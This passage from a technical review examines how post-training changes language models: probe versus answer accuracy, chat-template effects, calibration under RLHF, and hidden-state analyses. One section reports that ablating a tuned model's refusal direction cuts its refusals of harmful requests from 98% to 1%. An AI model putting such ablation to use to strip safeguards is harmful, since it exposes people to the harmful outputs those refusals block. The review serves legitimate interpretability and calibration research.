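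Confidence averaged 15.8 points higher on the first measure, 18.1 on the second and 26.8 on the third when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's turn. The difference was similar for correct and incorrect answers. Confidence across the four options should add up to 100%, but depending on the measure, it added up to 198–315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135–243% for answers in the user's turn. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points. In the percentage version, the question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the turn may not explain all of the difference.

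This matters for the gap because one common output score, which Gekhman and colleagues also used, is the probability that the model calls an answer correct when asked to check it. In a tuned model, that score depends on whose turn the answer appears in, whereas the plain text given to a base model has no turns. If the score rose equally for right and wrong answers, the effect would be like shifting the threshold.

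### Giving the tuned model the base model's prompt

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026), the base models did better than the tuned ones. The study grew out of a competition to extract facts from models of up to 32 billion parameters, without retrieval or fine-tuning. In one test, Khalil and Mourad asked for the areas of 100 places and accepted any figure within 5% of the correct area. They sampled 8 to 12 answers for each wording of each question and marked the question correct if the most common answer was correct. They gave base models sentences to complete, such as "The area of X is". They gave tuned models the question both through the chat interface and as the same sentence to complete.

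| Matched pair | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Correct answer in any sample: base → tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% → 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% → 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% → 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% → 87% |

The chat format explains none of the loss in the two Gemma 3 models, because the tuned models did no better with the base model's prompt. In Mistral Nemo, the completion prompt recovered three of the eight points lost, but a difference of eight points on 100 questions could be mostly chance. Khalil and Mourad also reported each model's result with its best wording, chosen on the same 100 questions, which favours models whose results vary more between wordings.

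The full competition system provides a second check. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 with completion prompts, and the tuned version scored 0.568 in a separate system built around chat, a difference of 0.116. When Khalil and Mourad ran both versions through the completion system, the tuned version scored 0.085 lower, so about a quarter of the original difference came from the chat system. The gap was also 0.085 for Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B. These comparisons may still favour the base models, because Khalil and Mourad designed the completion system around a base model.

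Their 100-question "knowledge probe" is a set of test questions, not a classifier on hidden states, so it measures only answer accuracy. This weakens their remark that the tuned model "forgot" facts. The fall from 95% to 69% means the correct figure appeared less often in about ten samples. Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe can rank an answer first even if the model never generates it, so the facts might still be in the tuned Gemma's hidden states. If so, tuning widened the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy; otherwise, both may have fallen together.

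### The format moves the probe too

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, compared the same three arms in eight matched pairs, using questions that invite a model to talk about itself. Base models disclaimed feelings or abilities ("I'm just an AI") in 12% of replies, tuned models without the template in 36%, and tuned models with it in 53%. Maczan also averaged the hidden states from a middle layer in each arm and drew a line from the base model's average to that of the tuned model with its template. The tuned model without the template fell between them in all eight pairs, on average 38% of the way along. Much of the distance therefore came from the template. The averages also reflect other differences between the replies, such as topic and style, and Maczan treats the result as supporting evidence only.

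A truth probe can be sensitive to much smaller changes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The statement stood alone in one condition, and in another it came between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the two probes' weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, although each probe worked well on its own kind of prompt. At some layers, a probe trained on bare statements did much worse when the instruction was added.

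The instruction also changed which tasks a probe could transfer to. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" transferred only weakly to factual statements without an instruction, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on them with one.

Poulis and colleagues tested whether extra text alone could cause this change. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. A nonsense sentence of the same length ("Green table running bright.") also changed the probe's direction, but less, and transfer stayed about the same as without an instruction. When they kept the opening question but dropped "Answer:", the probes were close to those for bare statements. The change seems to require both the question and the cue to answer it.

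All four models in that study were tuned, so it does not show whether base models react the same way. It does show that a frozen probe, trained on a base model with plain text, may fail on the tuned model in a chat template because of the prompt alone, even if post-training left the relevant information where it was. Before attributing the failure to post-training, a researcher should check whether the probe also fails on the same model in the other format. Training a new probe in each format avoids this error, although Poulis and colleagues found that instructions lowered even the best score of newly trained probes on some tasks.

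With open-ended replies, a probe can also pick up what the reply looks like. Villuri and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features of the visible text and compared it with probes on conclusions that Qwen3-4B wrote and two other language models judged. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 under strict marking and 0.97 under lenient marking, against 0.82 and 0.84 for the probes. Combining the two gave no improvement. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the mistakes were visible in the text.

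Marking answers by keyword added to the problem. Villuri and colleagues' keyword matching counted 15.7% of answers as correct, compared with 5.5% under the judges' strict standard. Keyword marks depend partly on how the text looks, so a probe can learn to predict them without detecting correctness. The text classifier again did about as well as the probes (0.87 against 0.86).

The visible cue can differ between models. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length alone often matches more elaborate methods of detecting false answers, and in its Mistral example the incorrect answers tended to be longer, not cut short. If a base model's wrong answers ramble or break off, while its tuned version writes tidy sentences whether right or wrong, a probe would do better on the base model for reasons unrelated to truth. That could produce a gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy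 that seems to disappear after post-training. So in open generation, the probe should be compared with the text classifier for each model, and only the accuracy it adds beyond the classifier's should count as hidden knowledge.

### The crossed design

The minimum experiment that can separate weights from format has four conditions: the base model with plain text, the base model with the chat template, the tuned model with plain text and the tuned model with the template. The three-arm studies leave out the second condition. If G is the probe-answer gap in each condition, the usual comparison between each model's normal format splits into two parts:

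G(tuned, template) − G(base, plain) = [G(tuned, plain) − G(base, plain)] + [G(tuned, template) − G(tuned, plain)]

Only the weights change in the first bracket, and only the format changes in the second. The difference can also be split using the base model with the template as the intermediate step. If the two splits give different values for the effect of the format, that effect depends on the weights and can't be described by a single number.

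The effects of the new weights and the template can also partly cancel out. Maczan counted how often models claimed experiences of their own ("I feel"). The rate was 5.5% for base models, 15% for tuned models given plain text and 1% for tuned models given the template. Comparing each model in its normal format gives a drop of 4.5 points, because the new weights raised the rate by 9.5 points and the template lowered it by 14.

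In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) ran all four conditions on 120 matched pairs. The task was to predict what people did in bargaining and other repeated games. With each model in its normal format, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, or about 9.7 wins for each loss. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. The base models therefore did better regardless of format, although the size of their lead might depend on it.

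For a study of the gap, each of the four conditions should have the measurements needed for any fair comparison, including a refitted probe, plus a few that concern the format itself:

- The task wording stays the same, and all four conditions get the same worked examples or none. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* does this for wording, with an extra condition in which the tuned model keeps its template but receives the base model's phrasing.
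- The researcher scores both the next-token choice and the written reply, and reports refusals and replies without an answer separately.
- The report gives the share of probability that falls on the permitted answers. Shapira and colleagues dropped pairs in which either model's share was below 80%. When they replaced a structured ending to the prompt with a looser one, the share fell from about 90% to below 10%.
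- Comparisons of the answer margin use its ranking, not its size. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) found much larger margins with the chat template in two tuned Qwen2.5 models, while the ordering of base and tuned models stayed the same.

The second condition requires choosing a template when a base model has none or has a different one from its tuned version. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* used the tuned model's template for both Qwen3-1.7B models, whose own templates differ, and a template from another model for Seed-OSS-36B-Base, which has none. Qwen3-8B-Base comes with the same template as its tuned version.

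Neither chat formatting nor plain text is natural for both base and tuned models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. Plain text can also work badly for a tuned model. Villuri and colleagues found that the answer margin of the tuned Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.89 with the chat template but only 0.60 with the base model's prompt. The base model itself reached 0.91 with that prompt. Post-training therefore hardly affected the ranking of the answers when each model received its normal format, but made it much worse when both received the plain prompt. The tuned 4B version did not have this problem and reached 0.98 with the base model's prompt.

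If base and tuned models differ with both plain text and the template, that is good evidence that the difference comes from the weights rather than the prompt format. If they differ with only one format, post-training may have changed what the model can do, or the format may be unfamiliar to one of the models. Testing both models with both formats is not enough to determine which.

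## What does post-training do to the accuracy and calibration of answers?

Post-training can change which answer a model gives and how much probability the model puts on that answer. Only the first change affects the probe-answer gap, because answer accuracy is the share of right answers, regardless of confidence. However, much of the research on answers before and after post-training measures the second change, and a loss of calibration is easy to mistake for a wider gap.

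### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers, can be written as

ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − confidence|

The sum runs over the bins. N is the total number of answers, n is the number in a bin, and accuracy and confidence are that bin's averages.

Suppose a model's 100 answers fall into two confidence bins. The first has 40 answers with an average confidence of 55%, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The second has 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 5 points in the first bin and 10 in the second, so ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 points. If post-training leaves every answer unchanged but raises every confidence to 99%, accuracy stays at 72%, but all the answers fall into one bin and ECE rises to 99 − 72 = 27 points.

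ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare, partly because some researchers use only the confidence in the chosen answer and others use the confidence in every option. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that ECE depends on how the bins are drawn, and that a model can bring it towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. That confidence would not help in deciding which answers to trust. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, here as the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. It compares answers to different questions, whereas the K of Gekhman and colleagues compares answers to the same question.

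### Calibration before and after post-training, 2022 to 2024

The early studies framed the debate, though their models are now several generations old. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt presented the options in a suitable format. In a quick side experiment, the researchers also tested an assistant trained from their base models with RLHF. It looked very miscalibrated, but dividing its scores by a temperature of 2.5 before turning them into probabilities largely fixed this on three evaluations. On a two-option question, that adjustment turns a confidence of 99% into 86%. This suggests that RLHF mostly exaggerated the existing differences between scores.

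The best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made this match much worse. On the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tested, the base and post-trained (RLHF) versions were about equally accurate on average.

Later results suggest that the single temperature is too simple. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a measure of how well its confidence identifies which answers to trust. Rescaling all scores by the same factor should have little effect on the second measure. They also fitted a temperature to ChatGPT's confidence on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, but this lowered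 ECE only from 45 points to 32. Part of the remaining error may come from their method, which estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. When all ten agree, the estimate is 100%, and no temperature can lower it.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, also concluded that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. Their method predicts a separate temperature for each token, and they report that it improves calibration by 10–50% over earlier corrections.

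### Which stage does the damage?

Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI compared models before and after post-training. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, also tested the stages in between, measuring LLaMA 7B's calibration on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Supervised fine-tuning worsened calibration, and the harm grew with each pass through the training data. Reinforcement learning after that caused almost no further harm. Accuracy stayed roughly stable throughout.

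This contradicts the usual explanation, which blames reinforcement learning. Suppose a model meets many questions that look alike to it, and answer A is right on 70% of them and answer B on 30%. Let p be the probability it gives to A. Next-token training minimises the average of −log(probability of the right answer), which here is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

and this is lowest at p = 0.7, the calibrated value. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

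0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest at p = 1. The model then answers A with full confidence and is wrong 30% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) develops this reasoning into a theory. It predicts calibrated answers after pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, provided the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The theory neither predicts nor rules out calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Written-out reasoning can also break calibration, even in a model that was not trained with reinforcement learning.

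The theory can be reconciled with Zhu and colleagues' results because its prediction covers questions that resemble the training data. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned for three passes over a small set of examples, then tested on Wikipedia facts and exam questions. Alpaca, a repetitive dataset written by a GPT model, gave the worst results. OpenAssistant, a more varied dataset written by volunteers, did less harm, and after one pass it improved calibration on MMLU. The damage therefore looks more like overfitting to narrow data than an inherent effect of supervised fine-tuning.

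Their finding about reinforcement learning is also weaker than it seems, because they ran that stage with LoRA, which they had found to protect calibration during supervised fine-tuning, and on a model that was already miscalibrated. We may not learn much from it about the much heavier reinforcement learning used to train current assistants.

### Confidence in words

An assistant can also state its confidence ("I am 90% sure"), which may differ from the probability it assigns to the answer. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated in several assistants. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 14.0 points with sampled probabilities and 6.8 with stated confidence. For Llama 2 70B Chat, ECE fell from 15.1 points to 7.1, but stated confidence was less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

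In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the reward models used in RLHF contribute to language models' stated overconfidence. They attached a high confidence score to one answer and a low score to an identical copy. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the high confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

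*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a slightly different result for a reward model from OpenAssistant. The model scored hedged answers lowest, at −1.86, but it also scored answers with a phrase of certainty (0.82) below plain answers (4.03).

Leng and colleagues then compared supervised checkpoints with the same models after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. Calibration mostly improved for Llama 3 8B, with ECE falling in nine of twelve comparisons, although they summarise the result as a loss of calibration. When Mistral 7B answered directly, ECE rose on five of six datasets, by at most 1.7 points.

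One of the Llama results shows how a model can become more confident and better calibrated at once. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with written-out reasoning rose from 54.8% to 73.9% after PPO, and ECE fell from 43.7 points to 25.7. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average stated confidence would have been about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. Calibration would then have improved because accuracy rose much more than confidence, which was already near 100%.

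The early studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues, OpenAI, and Zhu and colleagues used the model's probabilities, while Leng and colleagues used the confidence the model stated in words. Leng and colleagues also differed in starting from models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

### Newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that assistants are miscalibrated. The clearest evidence comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that average calibration error rose from 6 points to 22 across six matched pairs. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports errors of 30 to 47 points on TruthfulQA for six instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Size did not help, as Qwen2.5's error was 30 points at 7 billion parameters and 46 at 72 billion.

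That paper uses the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence, which reduced the errors to between 5 and 25 points. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the same idea, also without changing the tuned model's weights. If the base model can correct the tuned model's confidence, it presumably still has information about uncertainty that the tuned model's probabilities no longer show.

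In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the spread of a model's sampled answers predicted correctness less well in a chat model than in its base model, a loss that rescaling confidence would not fix. They asked the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 a thousand questions from each of two datasets and sampled 12 answers per question. The AUROC for predicting whether an answer was right was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 0.778 and 0.681 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each model's AUROC is based on its own set of mistakes, so the two models' figures are not perfectly comparable.

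Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question recovered about half of the difference and hardly changed the base model's result. This suggests that the chat model's answers depend more on the exact wording than the base model's do. Cox and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers came from changing the wording rather than from resampling with the same wording. With two paraphrases and six samples of each, this share would be about 17% for a model unaffected by wording. On Natural Questions, it was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model. The difference is modest, and it shrank with more paraphrases. Still, a gap measured with only one wording of each question may partly reflect an assistant's sensitivity to that wording.

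Developers seldom publish calibration figures for the strongest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OLMo 3, and found no calibration figures in any.

### Do the answers become more accurate?

The effect on accuracy depends on the task, and the clearest gain is on TruthfulQA. According to OpenAI, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this benchmark, and most of the improvement came after RLHF. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, the tuned model chose "Yes, you can" over the familiar saying. A base model may favor the saying because it is common in the training text, and post-training can teach it to choose the accurate answer instead. The model chose from listed answers, so it could not have improved by declining to answer. However, OpenAI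 did not check whether the post-training data included TruthfulQA questions.

Plain recall of facts tends to get worse after post-training. Wu, Khan and colleagues (*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, 2025) tested recall using prompts without instructions. Each prompt lists 50 examples followed by an unfinished one, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", and the model has to infer that a birth year comes next. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to 100 candidate answers, so guessing would score 1%. The test covers 20,000 facts of 50 kinds.

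In 12 of 13 comparisons, the tuned model scored below its base model. The median loss was about 4 points and the largest was 24. Some of the comparisons were:

| Base model | Base accuracy | Tuned version | Tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74.1% | Llama 2 Chat | 71.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 74.1% | Vicuna | 66.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.6% | Llama 2 Chat | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | Mistral Instruct | 63.9% |
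| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | OpenHermes 2.5 | 75.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.2% | Nous Hermes 2, supervised | 83.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.2% | Nous Hermes 2, with DPO | 81.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9% | Gemma Instruct | 51.1% |

The effect of post-training varies considerably with the recipe. Two developers post-trained the same Mistral base model, and one version lost 15 points while the other lost 4. The supervised version of Mixtral lost no points.

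Wu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reduces latent knowledge, meaning the facts that can be extracted from the model. But their test uses only output probabilities, so it measures answer accuracy, not probe accuracy. The format also favours base models, because an unexplained list of names and years looks like pretraining text, and assistants aren't trained to continue such lists. Unfamiliarity with the task could explain part of Gemma's 24-point loss. But Khalil and Mourad found that the tuned Gemma 3 models recalled fewer facts than their base models in both chat and completion formats, so format is unlikely to explain all such losses.

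Abstentions complicate these comparisons. For example, a base model might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 incorrectly. After post-training, it might answer 38 correctly and 22 incorrectly, and decline the other 40. Overall accuracy falls from 40% to 38%, but accuracy on attempted questions rises from 40% to 63%. Either figure alone would be misleading, because the tuned model makes far fewer false statements but also slightly fewer true ones.

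Most benchmarks report the first figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, drawing on work by Kalai and colleagues, note that benchmarks usually score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Measuring the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy requires separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers. When a model declines a question that the probe gets right, the model may not have preferred a wrong answer. Its output scores can show which answer it preferred.

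### Why overconfidence cannot widen the gap

With two options, the probability of A is σ(margin), where the margin is A's score minus B's and σ is the logistic function. The model picks A when the margin is above zero. The table below shows the probability of A after three different changes to the scores, for four invented questions with starting margins of +1.0, +0.4, −0.4 and +0.2.

| Correct answer | Original | All margins × 5 | 0.6 added to A's score | 0.3 added to B's score |
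|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 99% | 83% | 67% |
| A | 60% | 88% | 73% | 52% |
| B | 40% | 12% | 55% | 33% |
| B | 55% | 73% | 69% | 48% |
| Answer accuracy | 75% | 75% | 50% | 100% |

Multiplying the margins by 5 raises average confidence in the chosen answer from 62% to 87%. This makes the model overconfident, but every margin keeps its sign, so the model still answers A, A, B, A. If a probe gets all four questions right, the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is 25 points before and after. The answers also stay the same with more than two options, because multiplying all the scores by a positive number cannot change which is highest. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 5 reverses the change in confidence.

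Adding a constant to one option's score can change the answers. A bias towards A makes the model get the third question wrong and doubles the gap to 50 points, while a small bias towards B corrects the fourth answer and closes the gap. Changing the temperature cannot undo such a bias, because the correction requires a constant for each option. Base models have biases of this kind too. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option on MMLU with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply because even their 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing it.

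The argument assumes that the model gives its highest-scoring answer. If researchers instead sample answers from the model's probabilities, overconfidence affects accuracy. In the 70/30 example, a calibrated model answers A 70% of the time and is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the questions. After reinforcement learning, it always answers A and is right on 70%, so overconfidence has narrowed the gap. On questions where the top answer is wrong, overconfidence widens the gap.

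Answers of several tokens are another exception if researchers rank them by total probability. Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.4. A second answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and the second token has one equally likely alternative. The first answer is more likely, with a probability of 0.40 against 0.30. If sharpening squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them to add up to 1, the second answer becomes more likely, with a probability of about 0.35 against 0.31. Sharpening would not change the answer of a model that picks the most likely token at each step.

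For true-or-false questions, "overconfident" can mean two things. A model may become surer of whichever verdict it already preferred, which leaves its accuracy unchanged. Or it may become surer that any proposed answer is true, and this bias towards "true" can change its verdicts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found something close to the second. When tuned models rated four competing options, their confidence across the options added up to well over 100%. If every answer rated above 50% counts as true, such a model may accept several incompatible answers to one question, even if it still rates the correct one highest.

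## What does post-training change in the hidden states?

A probe can only find what the hidden states contain. Post-training changes the weights that compute them, so it could erase information about the right answer or rearrange it so that a probe trained on the base model no longer works. For simple facts, most of the evidence suggests that post-training rearranges this information modestly. There is much less evidence on harder questions.

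Du and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They used their Llama and Mistral pairs, plus a version of each base model that had only supervised fine-tuning.

### Where the models keep simple facts

Du and colleagues located facts by patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They paired statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Four worked examples came before each statement, and the prompt ended with "This statement is:", so that the model would reply TRUE or FALSE. For each pair, they:

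1. ran the model on the true statement and saved the hidden state of every token at every layer
2. ran it on the false statement, but with one hidden state replaced by its saved counterpart
3. recorded log(P(TRUE) ÷ P(FALSE)), where P is the probability of each reply
4. repeated this for every token and layer.

If replacing one hidden state moves the reply from FALSE towards TRUE, the answer depends on information at that position. Averaging this effect over all the pairs showed that the important positions were the subject, the object and the last token in both base and tuned models.

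The maps of the Llama base and Instruct models had correlations of 0.981 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements, and the supervised model's map matched the base model's about as well. One of the seven sets came from the supervised training data, so the result also covers facts that post-training had touched. The Mistral models gave similar figures except on negated translations, where the supervised model's map had a correlation of −0.08 with the base model's. That supervised model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements, so almost any patch seemed to work.

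These correlations compare where the information is but show little about how much there is. Du and colleagues scaled each map to its own range and set the lower half of the values to zero, so the two maps would be identical even if every patch had half as much effect in the tuned model. Individual positions also differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Hidden states patched from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but those patched from the tuned model into the base model often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the tuned model can still use the base model's representations and has also developed new ones. They present the patching results as heatmaps, without a success rate. A failed patch into the base model doesn't mean that the tuned model lost the fact, because a probe trained on the tuned model might still find it.

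### The truth direction

Du and colleagues then looked for a single direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones:

t = (average hidden state of true statements) − (average hidden state of false statements)

The truth directions were computed from the last token of each statement, at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. The directions from the base, supervised and Instruct versions of Llama had high cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

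The direction also works as a probe, σ(h · t), where h is the hidden state of a new statement. Du and colleagues built each probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table gives the accuracy for Llama.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
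| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Assorted scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Average | 89.5% | 92.7% | 93.2% |

On the Instruct model, the frozen base probe did as well as the model's own probe. It can even score slightly higher, because a difference of averages is not fitted to maximise accuracy and each probe is tested on a topic it was not trained on. Results were similar for the Mistral pair. The supervised Mistral model performed at chance on these statements, so Du and colleagues dropped it from this test.

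The first two columns matter more for the gap because their probes are refitted. Accuracy rose by 3 points on average, but the change ranged from a 4-point loss on inventors to a 14-point gain on cities. Probe accuracy can therefore change a lot while the truth direction stays nearly the same.

To find out whether the models use this direction, Du and colleagues added t to the hidden states of false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and checked whether the reply changed. Let D be P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements, the effect is

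effect = (D after − D before) ÷ (1 − D before)

so 1 means that the model became certain of TRUE. If D rises from −0.9 to 0.7, for example, the effect is 1.6 ÷ 1.9, or 0.84. In Llama Instruct, the model's own direction had effects of 0.62 to 0.88, and the base model's direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90. The tuned model's TRUE and FALSE replies therefore still depend on something very close to the base model's truth direction.

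### The refusal direction as a contrast

The method can also detect a change. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Llama Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the hidden states cut that rate to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8% of them.

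Differences in prompts and token positions may explain some of this contrast. The refusal test used each tuned model's chat template but an improvised template for the base model. It also took the direction from the fourth-last token in the Llama base model and from the last token in the Instruct model. However, Du and colleagues used the last token for both versions of Gemma 2 9B, and removing the base model's direction still left refusals at 87%, compared with 0% after removing the tuned model's own direction. The result for Qwen 1.5 0.5B is less clear than they suggest, because removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% left after removing the tuned model's own direction.

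Chat training sometimes strengthens a refusal mechanism that the base model already has. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post, reports this for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, but reports that chat training added a different mechanism in LLaMA 1 7B. LLaMA 1's training data predate ChatGPT, so the base model can't have picked up refusals from ChatGPT's replies.

### Tuned models settle on their next token later

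Du and colleagues compared truth directions at one early-to-middle layer. Larger differences appear further on. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, converted the hidden state after each layer into a prediction of the next token and measured how far this was from the model's own final prediction. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the probability of a token at the current layer, q is its probability at the end, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero once the prediction has settled.

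In six matched pairs of base and tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, the tuned model's intermediate predictions stayed further from its final prediction until later in the network than the base model's did. Overconfidence could produce this difference, because a sharper final prediction is further from the earlier ones. Zhou therefore matched the two models on the confidence of their final predictions, and the tuned models' distance was still greater by 0.43 to 0.76 units, depending on how the layers were converted into predictions.

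The chat template accounts for about half of the effect. When Zhou fed the models identical continuations, the tuned models' late distance exceeded the base models' by 1.18 units with the template and 0.55 without it.

Zhou also exchanged blocks of weights between the models. Putting the tuned model's late MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) into the base model delayed settling, and the reverse exchange made the tuned model settle earlier. Swapping early or middle MLPs had smaller effects. In Llama, the late block covers layers 19 to 31, well after layer 12, where Du and colleagues compared truth directions. So the truth direction could stay intact at layer 12 while later layers use it differently, which would change the answers without affecting the probe.

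Later settling can also distort a comparison made at one fixed layer. In this invented example, the same information becomes readable in both models, but later in the tuned one:

| Layer | Probe accuracy, base | Probe accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 70% | 60% |
| 18 | 85% | 72% |
| 22 | 85% | 85% |

A researcher who picked layer 18 because it worked best in the base model would report a loss of 13 points, while comparing each model's best layer shows no loss. The risk of this error is greatest for methods that apply the model's own output matrix at a middle layer, as Lu and colleagues did, because they measure the prediction that settles late. For trained probes it is only a possibility, since Zhou did not test whether information about truth also arrives later. The depth at which that information arrives does vary by task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that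 probes separated true from false simple facts almost perfectly from the early layers, but did so only in much later layers for arithmetic. This is another reason to choose the layer separately for each model.

Du and colleagues also searched the last layer for what changes a model's confidence after tuning. They examined entropy neurons, which scale all the output scores without changing their order, much as temperature does. They identified ten in each model, and the base and tuned versions shared eight to ten of them, with nearly the same strength. These neurons therefore do not explain the miscalibration of tuned models.

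### Inherited attention heads

A model has hundreds of attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) scored every head on how well a probe on its output could tell a truthful answer from a false one. The scores of a language model and of the image-reading models built from it correlated at 0.77 to 0.98. When the two models were tested on different data, the correlations in the Vicuna family fell to between 0.51 and 0.64, still well above the 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral 7B.

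A plausible reason is that the attention heads' weights differ much less between Vicuna and its image-reading descendants (by about 0.03 on average) than between Vicuna and Mistral (about 1.01).

This is limited evidence about matched pairs. Vicuna is itself a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so much of the comparison starts from a model that has already been through post-training. The probes also measure whether an answer agrees with a passage or image in the prompt, which is different from recalling a fact. And a correlation between scores would stay high even if every head got worse by the same amount.

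Choi and colleagues used a different test on two true matched pairs of base and tuned models. They used the base model's scores for each attention head to strengthen the high-scoring heads in the tuned model and weaken the others. Accuracy at judging answers rose from 35% to 37% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 39% to 48% in Vicuna. But judging from their figures, about half the test answers belonged to each class, so guessing would score about 50%. Vicuna's recall, the share of positive cases it caught, rose from 9% to 69%, while its precision stayed below 50%. The model had mostly switched from one reply to the other, which looks more like a shifted decision threshold than better use of information about truth.

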